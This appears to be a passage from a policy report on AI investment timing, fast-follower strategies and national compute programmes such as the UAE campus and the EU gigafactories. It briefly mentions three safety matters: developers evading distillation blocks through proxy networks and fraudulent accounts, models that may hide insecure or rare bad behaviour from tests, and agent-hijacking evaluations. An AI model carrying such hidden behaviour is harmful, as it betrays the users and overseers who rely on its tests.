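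Deploying now brings a gain at once and teaches the organisation something, which adds *d* to its capability. But its system captures only a share ρ of the later progress, because upgrades may require a new supplier or a redesign. The value of deploying is

*Akm* − *I* + δ*A*(*k* + *d*)[*m* + ρ(μ − *m*)].

An organisation that waits gains nothing at first. At the second date it sees *M* and deploys only if *AkM* exceeds *I*, so waiting is worth δ times the average of *AkM* − *I*, counting any loss as zero. A pilot costs *p* and raises the organisation's capability from *k* to *k* + ℓ, so it is worth the value of waiting at that higher capability, minus *p*.

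In this example, *A*, *k*, *m* and δ all equal 1, and deployment costs 1.5. The future quality of AI is either 1 or 3, with equal probability. Deployment adds 0.2 to the organisation's capability, while a pilot costs 0.2 and adds 0.5.

- Deploying now yields 1 − 1.5 + 1.2 × (1 + ρ). That is 0.94 if the system captures 20 percent of later progress, and 1.66 if it captures 80 percent.
- Waiting yields 0.75. If AI has not improved, the organisation does nothing. If its quality has reached 3, it gains 3 − 1.5, or 1.5, and this happens half of the time.
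- A pilot yields 1.30. With capability of 1.5, the organisation gains 1.5 × 3 − 1.5, or 3, in the good case and nothing in the bad one. The average is 1.5, less the 0.2 that the pilot cost.

The pilot is therefore better than a rigid deployment but worse than a flexible one. The pilot and deployment are equally good when the deployed system captures 50 percent of later progress. Doing nothing is the worst choice in this case, even though the future is very uncertain.

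The table changes one assumption at a time. The last two rows add the falling and rising prices from the illustration above. Tewari leaves out these price changes by keeping the cost of deployment the same at both dates.

| Assumption | Deploy, capturing 20% | Deploy, capturing 80% | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 0.94 | 1.66 | 1.30 | 0.75 |
| Future AI is better by 1 (quality 2 or 4) | 1.18 | 2.62 | 2.80 | 1.50 |
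| Deployment costs a third as much later | 0.94 | 1.66 | 2.30 | 1.50 |
| Deployment costs 2.5 times as much later | 0.94 | 1.66 | 0.18 | 0 |

In the second row, faster progress makes every choice more valuable. The pilot gains the most and is now worth more than even the flexible deployment. Waiting gains more than the rigid deployment but less than the flexible one. Tewari calls this the AI waiting paradox. An organisation that expects AI to improve quickly may have good reason to put off a large commitment, because a system installed today would miss much of the improvement.

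The share of later progress that a state captures depends mostly on the choices it makes when it buys. A state that runs open-weight models in a data centre can replace them as better ones appear, so it captures most of the progress in software but little in chips. A ministry that builds its forms, data and staff training around one foreign company's model may have to start again when it changes supplier. Flexibility also costs money, which the model of when to invest doesn't include.

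A pilot is worth paying for only if what people learn from it will still be useful with next year's models. If the pilot in the example added 0.1 to capability instead of 0.5, the lesson would be worth 0.15, less than the pilot's cost, and the government would do better to wait. A hospital trial can show whether patient data is in usable order, which mistakes doctors miss and who is responsible for correcting them. Those lessons will stay useful longer than practice with one chatbot's menus.

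A government can't learn some of these things by waiting. In a study of uncertain construction costs, with nuclear power plants as its example, Pindyck notes that an investor can watch the prices of labour and materials from outside, but learns how difficult the project is only as the work proceeds. Similarly, a government can follow chip prices in the news, but it will find out how long its health service takes to adopt AI only by trying.

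### When a rival is waiting too

Tewari accounts for competition only through a fixed cost of delay, which reduces the value of waiting or piloting. In the worked case, a cost of 0.36 would be enough to make the pilot no better than the rigid deployment.

A supplier's refusal to sell could cause such a loss. Suppose the government might be unable to buy next year, and a cut-off would also stop an installed system from capturing any later progress. Deploying now would then be better than the pilot if the chance of a cut-off were above about 29 percent, even if the installed system would otherwise capture only 20 percent of later progress. Malaysian companies might have put the chance that high in autumn 2026, while German companies would probably have put it much lower.

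Rivals complicate the decision further, because each government's best date to build depends on when the other builds. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, two governments each want to become their region's centre for AI computing. The first to build gains business worth $10 billion, and the cost of building falls over time. A government that builds second, or at the same time as its rival, has a net gain of $2 billion.

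| Year | Cost of building | Net gain to the first builder |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $10 billion | 0 |
| 2027 | $8 billion | $2 billion |
| 2028 | $6.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| 2029 | $5.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 2030 | $5 billion | $5 billion |

A government with no rival would wait until 2030 and gain $5 billion. A rival makes waiting risky, because if one government plans to build in 2030, the other can build in 2029 and gain $4.5 billion. The first would then rather build in 2028, and the second in 2027. Neither would go earlier, because being first in 2027 is worth no more than being second. One government therefore builds three years too early, and each gains $2 billion. For the first builder, that is $3 billion less than it could have gained by waiting.

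In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) showed that the threat of pre-emption makes two competitors' gains equal in this way. They also found that both can still adopt late if the advantage of being first is small enough. For example, if each government would gain $4.6 billion by building together in 2030 but only $4.5 billion by building first in 2029, both could wait.

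Fear of a rival doesn't always make countries invest sooner. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues find in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that even a tiny head start can make everyone else give up if competitors that are behind can't leap ahead. A middle power that saw no way to overtake the leading American laboratories would have no reason to hurry after them, and might spend its money on something else.

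Uncertainty can also protect the value of waiting. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* models two companies that invest repeatedly and finds that they invest together at the best date if demand is volatile enough. *Networks, options and preemptions* finds that the threat of pre-emption usually makes the leader invest too early, but can delay the first investment by making simultaneous adoption more likely.

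*The Timing of New Technology Adoption* finds that competition substantially changed when American hospitals bought MRI scanners. Most of the effect came from business stealing, in which a hospital with a scanner takes patients from its neighbours, and less came from hospitals buying early to forestall a competitor.

For states, the same distinction separates computing for sale from computing for public services. Data centres in Malaysia and Thailand may compete for the same foreign customers, so each country has reason to worry about the other's plans. A French tax office loses nothing when a German one installs a better system, so the French government can wait without worrying that Germany will buy first, unless the German purchase uses up chips that France will need.

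### Forecasters who expected too little

A country that waits also has to predict when AI will be good enough to act on. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Progress was underestimated most by the general public and by superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

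Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time by the end of the year, and it did so in April. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median guess for when AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

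Other forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI reviewed a survey of forecasts for 2025 and found that most of the median predictions were close. Respondents expected a top score of 40 percent on FrontierMath by the end of that year, and the best model scored 40.7 percent. They were clearly wrong only about Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where their prediction was 20 percentage points too low. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on GDP or employment yet. So a government waiting for AI to raise national income has missed less than one waiting for AI to become capable.

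If planners underestimate progress, they should not necessarily buy more chips today, because faster progress makes today's capability cheaper sooner. In Tewari's model, faster progress favours the pilot. But it also makes doing nothing until the evidence is complete riskier. In Dixit and Pindyck's theory, waiting brings better information but never complete information, and an investor should act once the expected benefits are far enough above the cost.

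Building time matters more than forecasting errors. AI could do the three-hour tasks about eight months earlier than most forecasters expected, while a data centre in Germany takes about 42 months to get its first chips running. If the German government waited to see a capability before approving a site, it would be years late even with perfect forecasts, unless it could rent computing in the meantime.

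## Following a few months behind the leaders

A government can also pay for AI development every year while leaving the most expensive discoveries to others. It keeps a laboratory, staff and chips at work, and aims to match what the leaders could do a few months earlier. If it wants a new capability, it could have it within months, while a country that has waited saves that money but may need years to build a data centre and find people to run it.

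In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht distinguishes two kinds of "fast follower". An independent follower develops everything itself, but more slowly than the leaders. It spends almost as much as they do and never has the best model on the market, so Leicht sees little reason to be one. A dependent follower watches the leaders and copies what works. This costs far less, but only while the leaders' work is visible enough to copy.

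### How a follower catches up

Knowing that something works is valuable even without the details. OpenAI didn't publish how it trained o1, a 2024 model that reasons at length before it answers, but every other developer could see from the release that the approach was worth trying. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, about four months later and published its method for anyone to use.

Followers also hire people who already know what works. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) find that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. They think these countries could persuade many of these researchers to return. But the count includes people who left long ago for American companies, and a highly cited academic may never have run a large training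 job.

A follower can skip most of the training by downloading an open-weight model and training it a little further on its own language, laws or medical records. Developers have commercial reasons to allow this. Moonshot, for example, stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that releasing the weights lets other companies run K3 on their own machines, so the model can spread further than Moonshot could take it alone.

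Distillation works on closed models too. The follower sends a leader's model many questions, keeps the good answers (code that runs, for example, or proofs that pass verification) and trains its own model to produce answers like them. Leading developers forbid competitors to do this and block accounts they suspect of it. After a joint investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee reported in November that major Chinese developers got round the blocks with proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. A European or Korean public laboratory could hardly do the same to companies whose models its government also wants to buy. It could distil open-weight models if their licences allow it.

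Finally, repeating a known result takes less computing every year. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Better algorithms for image recognition halved the computing needed about every nine months.

Some followers have done much better than that. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. The model scored slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. GPT-5 had come out less than six months earlier and took about eleven times as much computing to train. If the computing needed for a given capability halves every nine months, it would fall by a little over a third in that time. The rest of the difference must come from better methods, distillation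 or errors in the estimates. Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative.

### Measuring the lag

Researchers measure how far behind a follower is by finding the date when a leading closed model first did equally well. They mostly study open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the first day a publicly available closed model reached an open model's score on a general index and the day the open model's weights became public. Epoch AI measures the lag for every day from January to May 2026, using the best open model available on each day. It counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed model unless the closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. Requiring the open model to have the higher score raises the average lag from four months to six.

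The US government's testing centre, CAISI, uses a method from school examinations. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. CAISI (2026) applied this to DeepSeek V4 Pro, including on some tests its developer could not have seen. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a later CAISI report, covers another Chinese model. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked only at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate for the same skill.

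| Source | Published | Follower and skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open model each day, general | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general | 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
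| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general | 64 days at release |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, general | 175 days at release |

Leicht's four-month figure from June 2026 is therefore near the lower end. In the same interview, he said a twelve-month lead might be more realistic.

Estimates of the lag differ largely because they use different tests. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the public science test GPQA-Diamond, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 44 and 78. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post covering 17 benchmarks, finds the same pattern, with a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers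 may be tuning their models to the public tests, and a test can't separate models well when most score above 90 percent. A government should trust the private results more than the public ones, and a trial on its own work most.

The lag also depends on the task. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 at building the visible parts of websites. But in a joint test by the British and American institutes, K3 never gained full control of a target in 41 attempts to exploit software flaws, while the best American models did so in 20 on average (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the difference. This is plausible because the public versions of American models refuse many hacking requests,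 which leaves fewer answers to copy. But Moonshot may also have put less effort into hacking.

The lag at release understates how far behind a model's users are, because the lag grows by a day each day until a successor appears. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot released its weights in late July. K3.1 Pro followed 100 days later, so someone who used only Moonshot's models was 195 days behind by then and had been 145 days behind on average. In general, the average lag is the lag at release plus half the time between releases.

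A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much worse the follower's model is. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro scores 460 points below GPT-5.5, and every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro would therefore have about a 7 percent chance of solving a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time.

### Cheaper for followers, better for leaders

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of the same progress. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance costs less every year, so more countries can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance every year. Large investors benefit from this too, so they keep finding new capabilities first while older ones spread.

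Suppose a follower has 1/*R* of the leader's training compute, and each laboratory's effective compute (its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms) grows *G*-fold a year. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after ln *R* / ln *G* years. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve about 2.5-fold, the rate for image recognition, *G* is 12.6. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is then 11 months behind, and one with a hundredth is 22 months behind, though copying shortens these lags.

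The follower stays 11 months behind only if its compute also grows fivefold a year. If its finance ministry approves a fixed annual budget, the follower gains only from better algorithms and cheaper chips. At the rates Pilz and colleagues cite, its effective compute then grows about 3.6-fold a year, so its models keep improving but fall roughly six months further behind the leaders each year.

Following a few months behind the leaders is fine for some purposes. Pilz and colleagues point out that many tasks have a performance ceiling. Once a model reads handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy, for example, a better one adds almost nothing. The access effect is enough for this kind of work. The performance effect matters more where countries or companies compete directly, as in trading or some military uses, because even a small lead can bring most of the reward.

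Network defence is the clearest case of this. UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with the best closed models can fix flaws before attackers have equally good models without safeguards. A country that relies on open-weight models has no such time, because attackers can download them on the same day. In the autumn of 2026, attackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports cited by the US House Homeland Security Committee, they used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

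### A shared allied model

In their May 2026 essay *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo propose that middle powers jointly fund an open-weight model one or two steps behind the frontier. They expect most of the profit from AI to go to chipmakers and to the organisations that use models. They expect companies that sell models to earn less, because customers can switch suppliers by changing a line of configuration. Open models also limit what the leaders can charge. At the time of the essay, a million tokens of output cost $25 from Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.15 from the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5.

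They also argue that most organisations have little use for the best model. Existing models can help a tax authority look for fraud, but officials must justify each adverse decision in law and defend it on appeal, and a better model speeds up this work only slightly. Similarly, the United States spent $27 billion from 2009 on digitising hospital records, and more than a decade later doctors were spending about half their day filling them in. If this is right, a country loses little by being a few months behind and gains more from reorganising how its offices work.

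The shared model would insure the coalition against losing access to frontier models or one supplier locking in the market. If neither happened, the coalition would still have a useful computing cluster. Garicano and Saa-Requejo call the project "probably affordable". They note that private investment in AI in 2025 was $12.4 billion in China, compared with $286 billion in the United States.

The final training run is affordable. DeepSeek's V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, and Epoch AI's figures imply that Kimi K2.5 would have taken about 4.9 million at the same efficiency. Renting H100s for the Kimi run at October 2026 prices would cost less than $15 million. Salaries, data, failed experiments and the chips to serve users would cost many times more, and newer models are larger. Still, a dependent follower could spend far less than the $500 billion needed for the frontier project.

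One reader of the essay asked why Europe should pay to enter a market that will be unprofitable by the essay's own forecast, when it could support companies that use the models instead. The justification has to be the model's value as insurance, since other models already put pressure on prices. Moonshot and Z.ai release strong open models, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. A coalition model would lower prices much further only if the others stopped releasing theirs.

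That is also when it would be hardest to build. If the leaders stopped releasing open models and publishing their methods, a coalition that had learned by distilling those models and reading those methods would have to continue as Leicht's independent follower. It would still have its staff, its cluster and its last model, much more than a country starting from nothing would have. But it would fall further behind unless its members were willing to spend much more.

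Abecassis and colleagues think following is adequate for many commercial uses but not for a country's security, and they want these states to build a frontier model together. They note that even open models come with conditions. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, prohibits most military uses. A shared model would solve this problem because the members would write the licence.

Leicht doubts that the United States would accept a capable allied follower, because every dangerous capability American companies developed would be available to terrorists and hostile states four months later. The follower would also undercut American companies while they were still recovering their costs. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, similarly says that developers earn back much of a model's training cost in its first few months on the market (quoted in Willison, 2026).

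Some in Washington do, however, support open models that aren't Chinese. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American ones, which Congress advanced in September. Washington might welcome a model from an allied country if it were good enough to replace Chinese models but too weak to compete with Anthropic's.

### If the leaders hide their best models

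All the measured lags compare followers with models that outsiders can test. If an American laboratory uses a model privately for six months before releasing it, a follower that is four months behind the public frontier is ten months behind the real one. Developers sometimes withhold their best models from general release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026.

When followers succeed, leading developers have more reason to restrict access to their models. A developer that loses customers to a copy within months can hide its model's reasoning, limit who may use the model, or keep it for its own research. Governments may also push for restrictions. Abecassis and colleagues predicted in 2025 that security agencies would try to stop the release of open-weight models once these became dangerous enough.

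Chinese developers could also restrict access to their models. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A country can keep running any model it has already downloaded, but by the earlier calculation it would soon fall far behind.

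### Building on a rival's models

The House investigation, published on 20 November 2026, is about American companies, but it also applies to any country that follows the leaders by using Chinese models. The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, says the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. They chose them because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models.

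The committees compare this with Huawei's network equipment. Small American carriers kept buying it after a 2012 warning, and Congress later set aside $5 billion to replace it. They think models could be harder to remove, because a developer can adapt one, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from. They also believe the low prices are deliberate policy, and cite researchers at a Chinese state academy who described the policy as combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding" to create lasting dependence on Chinese technology.

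The comparison is only partly convincing. UK AISI notes that people can run open-weight models without sending data to the developer, and that the developer can't change or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. In those respects, a downloaded Chinese model leaves its user less exposed than an American model rented through the cloud. The remaining danger is that the model itself may write insecure code or behave badly in rare situations that ordinary tests miss. There is little evidence so far that Chinese models do this by design. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly known attack CAISI tried for taking control of an AI agent, though more persistent attacks worked better on it than on American models.

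American pressure may matter more to allies than the technical risk. In October the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the computer systems of federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). A ministry that builds on Chinese models could find it harder to get access to restricted American ones. But avoiding Chinese models would leave a government further behind the frontier. On 3 December, by Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model was 177 days behind and the best Chinese one 93, a difference of almost three months.

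### Whether the lag will grow

If AI speeds up research mainly inside the leading laboratories, followers will fall further behind. Even if the lag stayed the same length, faster progress would widen the gap in capability. Anthropic's models have recently been improving about twice as fast as before, so a four-month lag now contains about as much progress as an eight-month lag used to. Leicht concludes that a follower does not help a country that fears compounding leads, because by the time the follower had an equivalent model, the leader would have used its own to get further ahead.

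The measured lag has not clearly grown. Epoch AI's average was three months for the period from 2023 to October 2025 and four months for early 2026, but UK AISI's estimate for hacking was six to ten months through most of 2025 and then fell to between four and seven. UK AISI warned that its result did not show whether open models would match the big jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. In September an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Catching up took five months, no longer than it had for earlier advances.

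Those results date from before the United States restricted renting chips to Chinese companies. Moonshot expects that losing all its computing abroad would lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year. Its users would then be three months further behind on average, even if each new model were as close to the frontier on release as the last. A country that follows the leaders by downloading Moonshot's models would face the same delay, although the American rule is aimed at China.

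## What countries that invested early and late have to show for it

The European Union announced its AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training and running models, in February 2025. Three months later the United Arab Emirates broke ground on an AI campus near Abu Dhabi. By December 2026 the UAE had finished its first two buildings there, and the EU was still collecting bids.

The table compares nine programmes. The figures in the last six rows are from 2025. The final column shows how long each country's main public AI machine would take to repeat the training of DeepSeek V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours. This assumes that the machine does nothing else and runs as efficiently as DeepSeek's.

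| Programme | First large commitment | Money | Compute running | Owner and operator | Time to repeat DeepSeek V3's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | May 2025 | About $30 billion for the campus | None yet at the campus; 200 megawatts in testing | G42 group, with American partners | About 12 hours, once full of B200s |
| Saudi Arabia | May 2025 | State company Humain seeks a first $2.5 billion | No confirmed total | Humain; American cloud companies | – |
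| EU | February 2025 | €30 billion, of which €1 billion is firm EU money | No gigafactory; the JUPITER supercomputer equals about 24,000 H100s | Public research bodies | 5 days |
| Britain | 2023 | £225 million for Isambard-AI; up to £1 billion more by 2030 | 5,448 Nvidia chips | University of Bristol | 3 weeks |
| France | February 2025 | €109 billion, mostly private | Jean Zay supercomputer, with 1,456 H100s | Public research bodies | 11 weeks |
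| Canada | December 2024 | C$2 billion over five years | Small research clusters | Universities and institutes | – |
| India | March 2024 | About $1.2 billion over five years | About 38,000 chips for subsidised rental | Private companies | Chips spread over many sites |
| Japan | November 2024 | ¥10 trillion by 2030, including chip factories | 6,128 H200s in the ABCI 3.0 supercomputer | National research institute | 19 days |
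| South Korea | June 2025 | $75 billion | Government bought about 13,000 chips | Private cloud companies operate them | Chips split among three companies |

Most of the amounts in the money column are promises, and they cover different things. France's €109 billion is the total that investors plan to spend, while Britain's £225 million paid for a working supercomputer.

The public machines are small compared with those of American laboratories, but JUPITER, in Germany, could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek V3 in a working week, and that of the newer Kimi K2.5 in about nine days. A European public laboratory could therefore carry out the final run, though the experiments before it would need much more computing. The laboratory would also have to take JUPITER away from climate scientists and its other users.

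### The UAE's campus

The UAE began early. It appointed a minister for AI in 2017, and in 2023 a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 40B, which led a popular ranking of open models. Meta's Llama 2 overtook it within about two months. The institute trained Falcon on 384 chips rented from Amazon, so the country's best-known early success needed money and researchers but no large data centre at home.

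The campus is a much bigger investment, and mainly a bet on hosting. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a planned five-gigawatt campus, starting with one gigawatt, with the Emirati company G42 leading a group of American partners. Under the original plan, OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle would operate the first gigawatt as Stargate UAE.

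On 8 December 2026 G42's data-centre company, Khazna, announced that it had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts of the UAE-US AI campus. The buildings are now in commissioning, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. During commissioning, engineers test the power and cooling before customers use the site. Nagraj (2026) reports in *UAE–US AI Campus* that Khazna is also about to deliver a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, another emirate.

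Getting this far took 19 months, close to the 22 months that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate for a typical Emirati project. At two kilowatts per chip, the two buildings' 200 megawatts could power 100,000 B200s, with more than nine times JUPITER's computing power. But that is only 4 percent of the planned campus's capacity, and the rest will be harder to supply with electricity. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that the full campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the country's current electricity demand.

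#### Building under fire

In March 2026 Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that hosted American forces and damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. Stan (2026) reports in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* that the data centres' services were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate as a target and showed it on a map beside Al Dhafra Air Base, where the United States stations aircraft. In July satellite images showed damage to two more Amazon data centres, in Bahrain, after Iran said it had fired missiles at them.

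The UAE has reportedly responded by redesigning the campus. Stan cites a Reuters report, based on six unnamed sources, that planners want to replace the single ten-square-mile site with a network of smaller ones around the country. They have discussed putting some facilities underground, placing the most sensitive military work inside mountains, and surrounding sites with air defences. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan, or how it would affect the cost and schedule.

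Spreading out the chips protects them better against missiles but makes them less useful for large training runs. A dispersed network would therefore suit a country better if it wants to serve AI to its region than if it wants to train frontier models.

Construction has continued in the meantime. In September Khazna said it had seen no slowdown in customer demand and still planned to have the first 200 megawatts running by the end of the year, according to a Bloomberg report in the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية, *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Khazna is close to that schedule, as the buildings were still in testing in December. The same report says the campus has reportedly stopped using the Stargate name for its first phase and OpenAI has cut back its plans for Stargate sites in other countries. OpenAI says it is still making good progress in the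 UAE.

The UAE also has AI investments abroad. In July the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX raised $49 billion for AI deals, and state-backed investors from the region own stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. Iranian strikes can't destroy these shareholdings. But a minority stake mainly brings income, and would not have kept Claude Fable 5 available to Emirati users in June 2026.

### Saudi Arabia's larger plan

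Saudi Arabia set up its national AI company, Humain, in May 2025, and the company plans to build more than 6 gigawatts of data centre capacity. Al-Eqtisadiah reports that Humain wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. At Leicht's estimate of $92,000 to $100,000 per chip, including the data centre, that would pay for about 50 megawatts, less than 1 percent of the plan. Humain could borrow against the money to build more, but it still has to raise most of the financing.

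The American projects in Saudi Arabia are more definite and much smaller. Amazon has promised up to 50 megawatts by 2028 in the country's first AI zone, and Microsoft said its Saudi cloud region would open to customers in November 2026. Both companies can provide useful services, but they would operate the machines, so they could cut off Saudi customers if the US government ordered it.

Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, told Bloomberg that Gulf funds can build and power data centres. But he said the projects risk becoming high-tech property with no servers inside unless Western cloud companies make long commitments and the projects clearly comply with American rules. The war makes such commitments harder to get. An adviser to data-centre operators said local investors were undeterred, while some foreign ones were carrying on as before and others were waiting to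 see what happens. Saudi Arabia is also exposed. In December, MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026) appeared alongside news that the owner of Kingdom Centre, a Riyadh skyscraper, had ordered repairs after a strike by Yemen's Houthi movement.

According to Chatham House, Humain promotes Arabic models as an alternative to American and Chinese ones, while Huawei and other Chinese companies provide much of the cloud technology that the Saudi government uses. This gives Saudi Arabia some choice of supplier, but Washington may see its ties to Chinese companies as a reason to limit its access to chips.

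### The EU's gigafactories

The European Commission first planned to use a €20 billion facility to support up to five gigafactories, according to an official statement reprinted by Commersant. Digital Watch reports in *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects* that an informal call drew 76 proposals from 16 countries.

The formal process took longer. The EU adopted the legal basis in January 2026. EuroHPC JU, the joint body through which the EU and European governments buy supercomputers, had hoped to open the bidding in February but opened it on 30 July. It later moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December for the large sites and 4 February 2027 for the medium ones, so that governments could finish their budget procedures (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026).

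The EU's AI gigafactories are meant to be operating by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Winners have up to 18 months from signing the contract to open their sites, so a consortium that signed in June 2027 could open as late as December 2028, almost four years after the announcement, and still meet its obligations.

#### What the tender requires

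News reports described seven sites with at least 100,000 of the latest chips each. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) sets lower requirements, because it counts H100-equivalents and allows the sites to grow in two phases.

| Requirement or payment, per site | Four medium sites | Three large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum in phase 1, in H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum in phase 2, in H100-equivalents | 75,000 | 100,000 |
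| Minimum power in phase 2 | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |
| Firm EU money, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money if the next budget allows, phase 2 | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

A medium gigafactory in its first phase could therefore be barely larger than JUPITER. Together, the seven sites must have at least 220,000 H100-equivalents in phase 1, about what 100,000 B200s provide. OpenAI's Abilene site was already running roughly that many Nvidia chips in December 2025, and the UAE's first two buildings could hold as many.

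The phase 2 minimum is 600,000 H100-equivalents. The Commission says the gigafactories and the EU's existing smaller "AI factories" would together more than double the bloc's AI computing capacity (Quartz, 2026). But if the world's total keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will reach around 150 million H100-equivalents by mid-2028, and the full 600,000 would be 0.4 percent of that.

Bidders may build more than the minimum, and the power requirement gives them a reason to. The seven sites must reach at least 930 megawatts in phase 2 unless a bidder can justify less. At two kilowatts per chip, that could power about 465,000 B200s, equivalent to more than a million H100s. Later chips would do more computing with the same power. Waiting has also made the minimum cheaper to meet. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving at the recent rate of 49 percent a year, a given amount of computing will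 cost about a quarter as much in mid-2028 as it did in early 2025.

#### Who pays

The planned funding for Europe's seven AI gigafactories is €30 billion, with €10 billion from the EU and national governments and €20 billion from private investors. Most of it isn't guaranteed (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*). The EU has firmly committed €1 billion, which governments must at least match, bringing the firm public total to about €2 billion, or 7 percent of the €30 billion. A further €4 billion from the EU, again with matching national money, depends on a budget that member states haven't yet agreed on.

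The EU will spend its share on computing time, not construction. Payments start when a site opens and continue for five years, so taxpayers owe nothing if a gigafactory is never finished. The EU's contribution can't exceed 17 percent of a site's spending on computing equipment. To receive the full €1 billion, a large site would have to spend about €5.9 billion on equipment, more than the €4 billion to €5 billion that EuroHPC JU gives as the likely minimum cost of a whole gigafactory.

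The EU buys time on a managed service for researchers, small companies and public offices. About half of that time is for development platforms, where users train and adapt models, and the rest is for ready-made AI services. A town council with no AI engineers could use the ready-made services but could do little with bare chips.

The two phases also let the EU see how the first machines are used before it decides whether to pay for the rest. But the next EU budget will determine when it decides, even if there isn't good evidence of demand by then.

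### Does buying computing time give Europe control?

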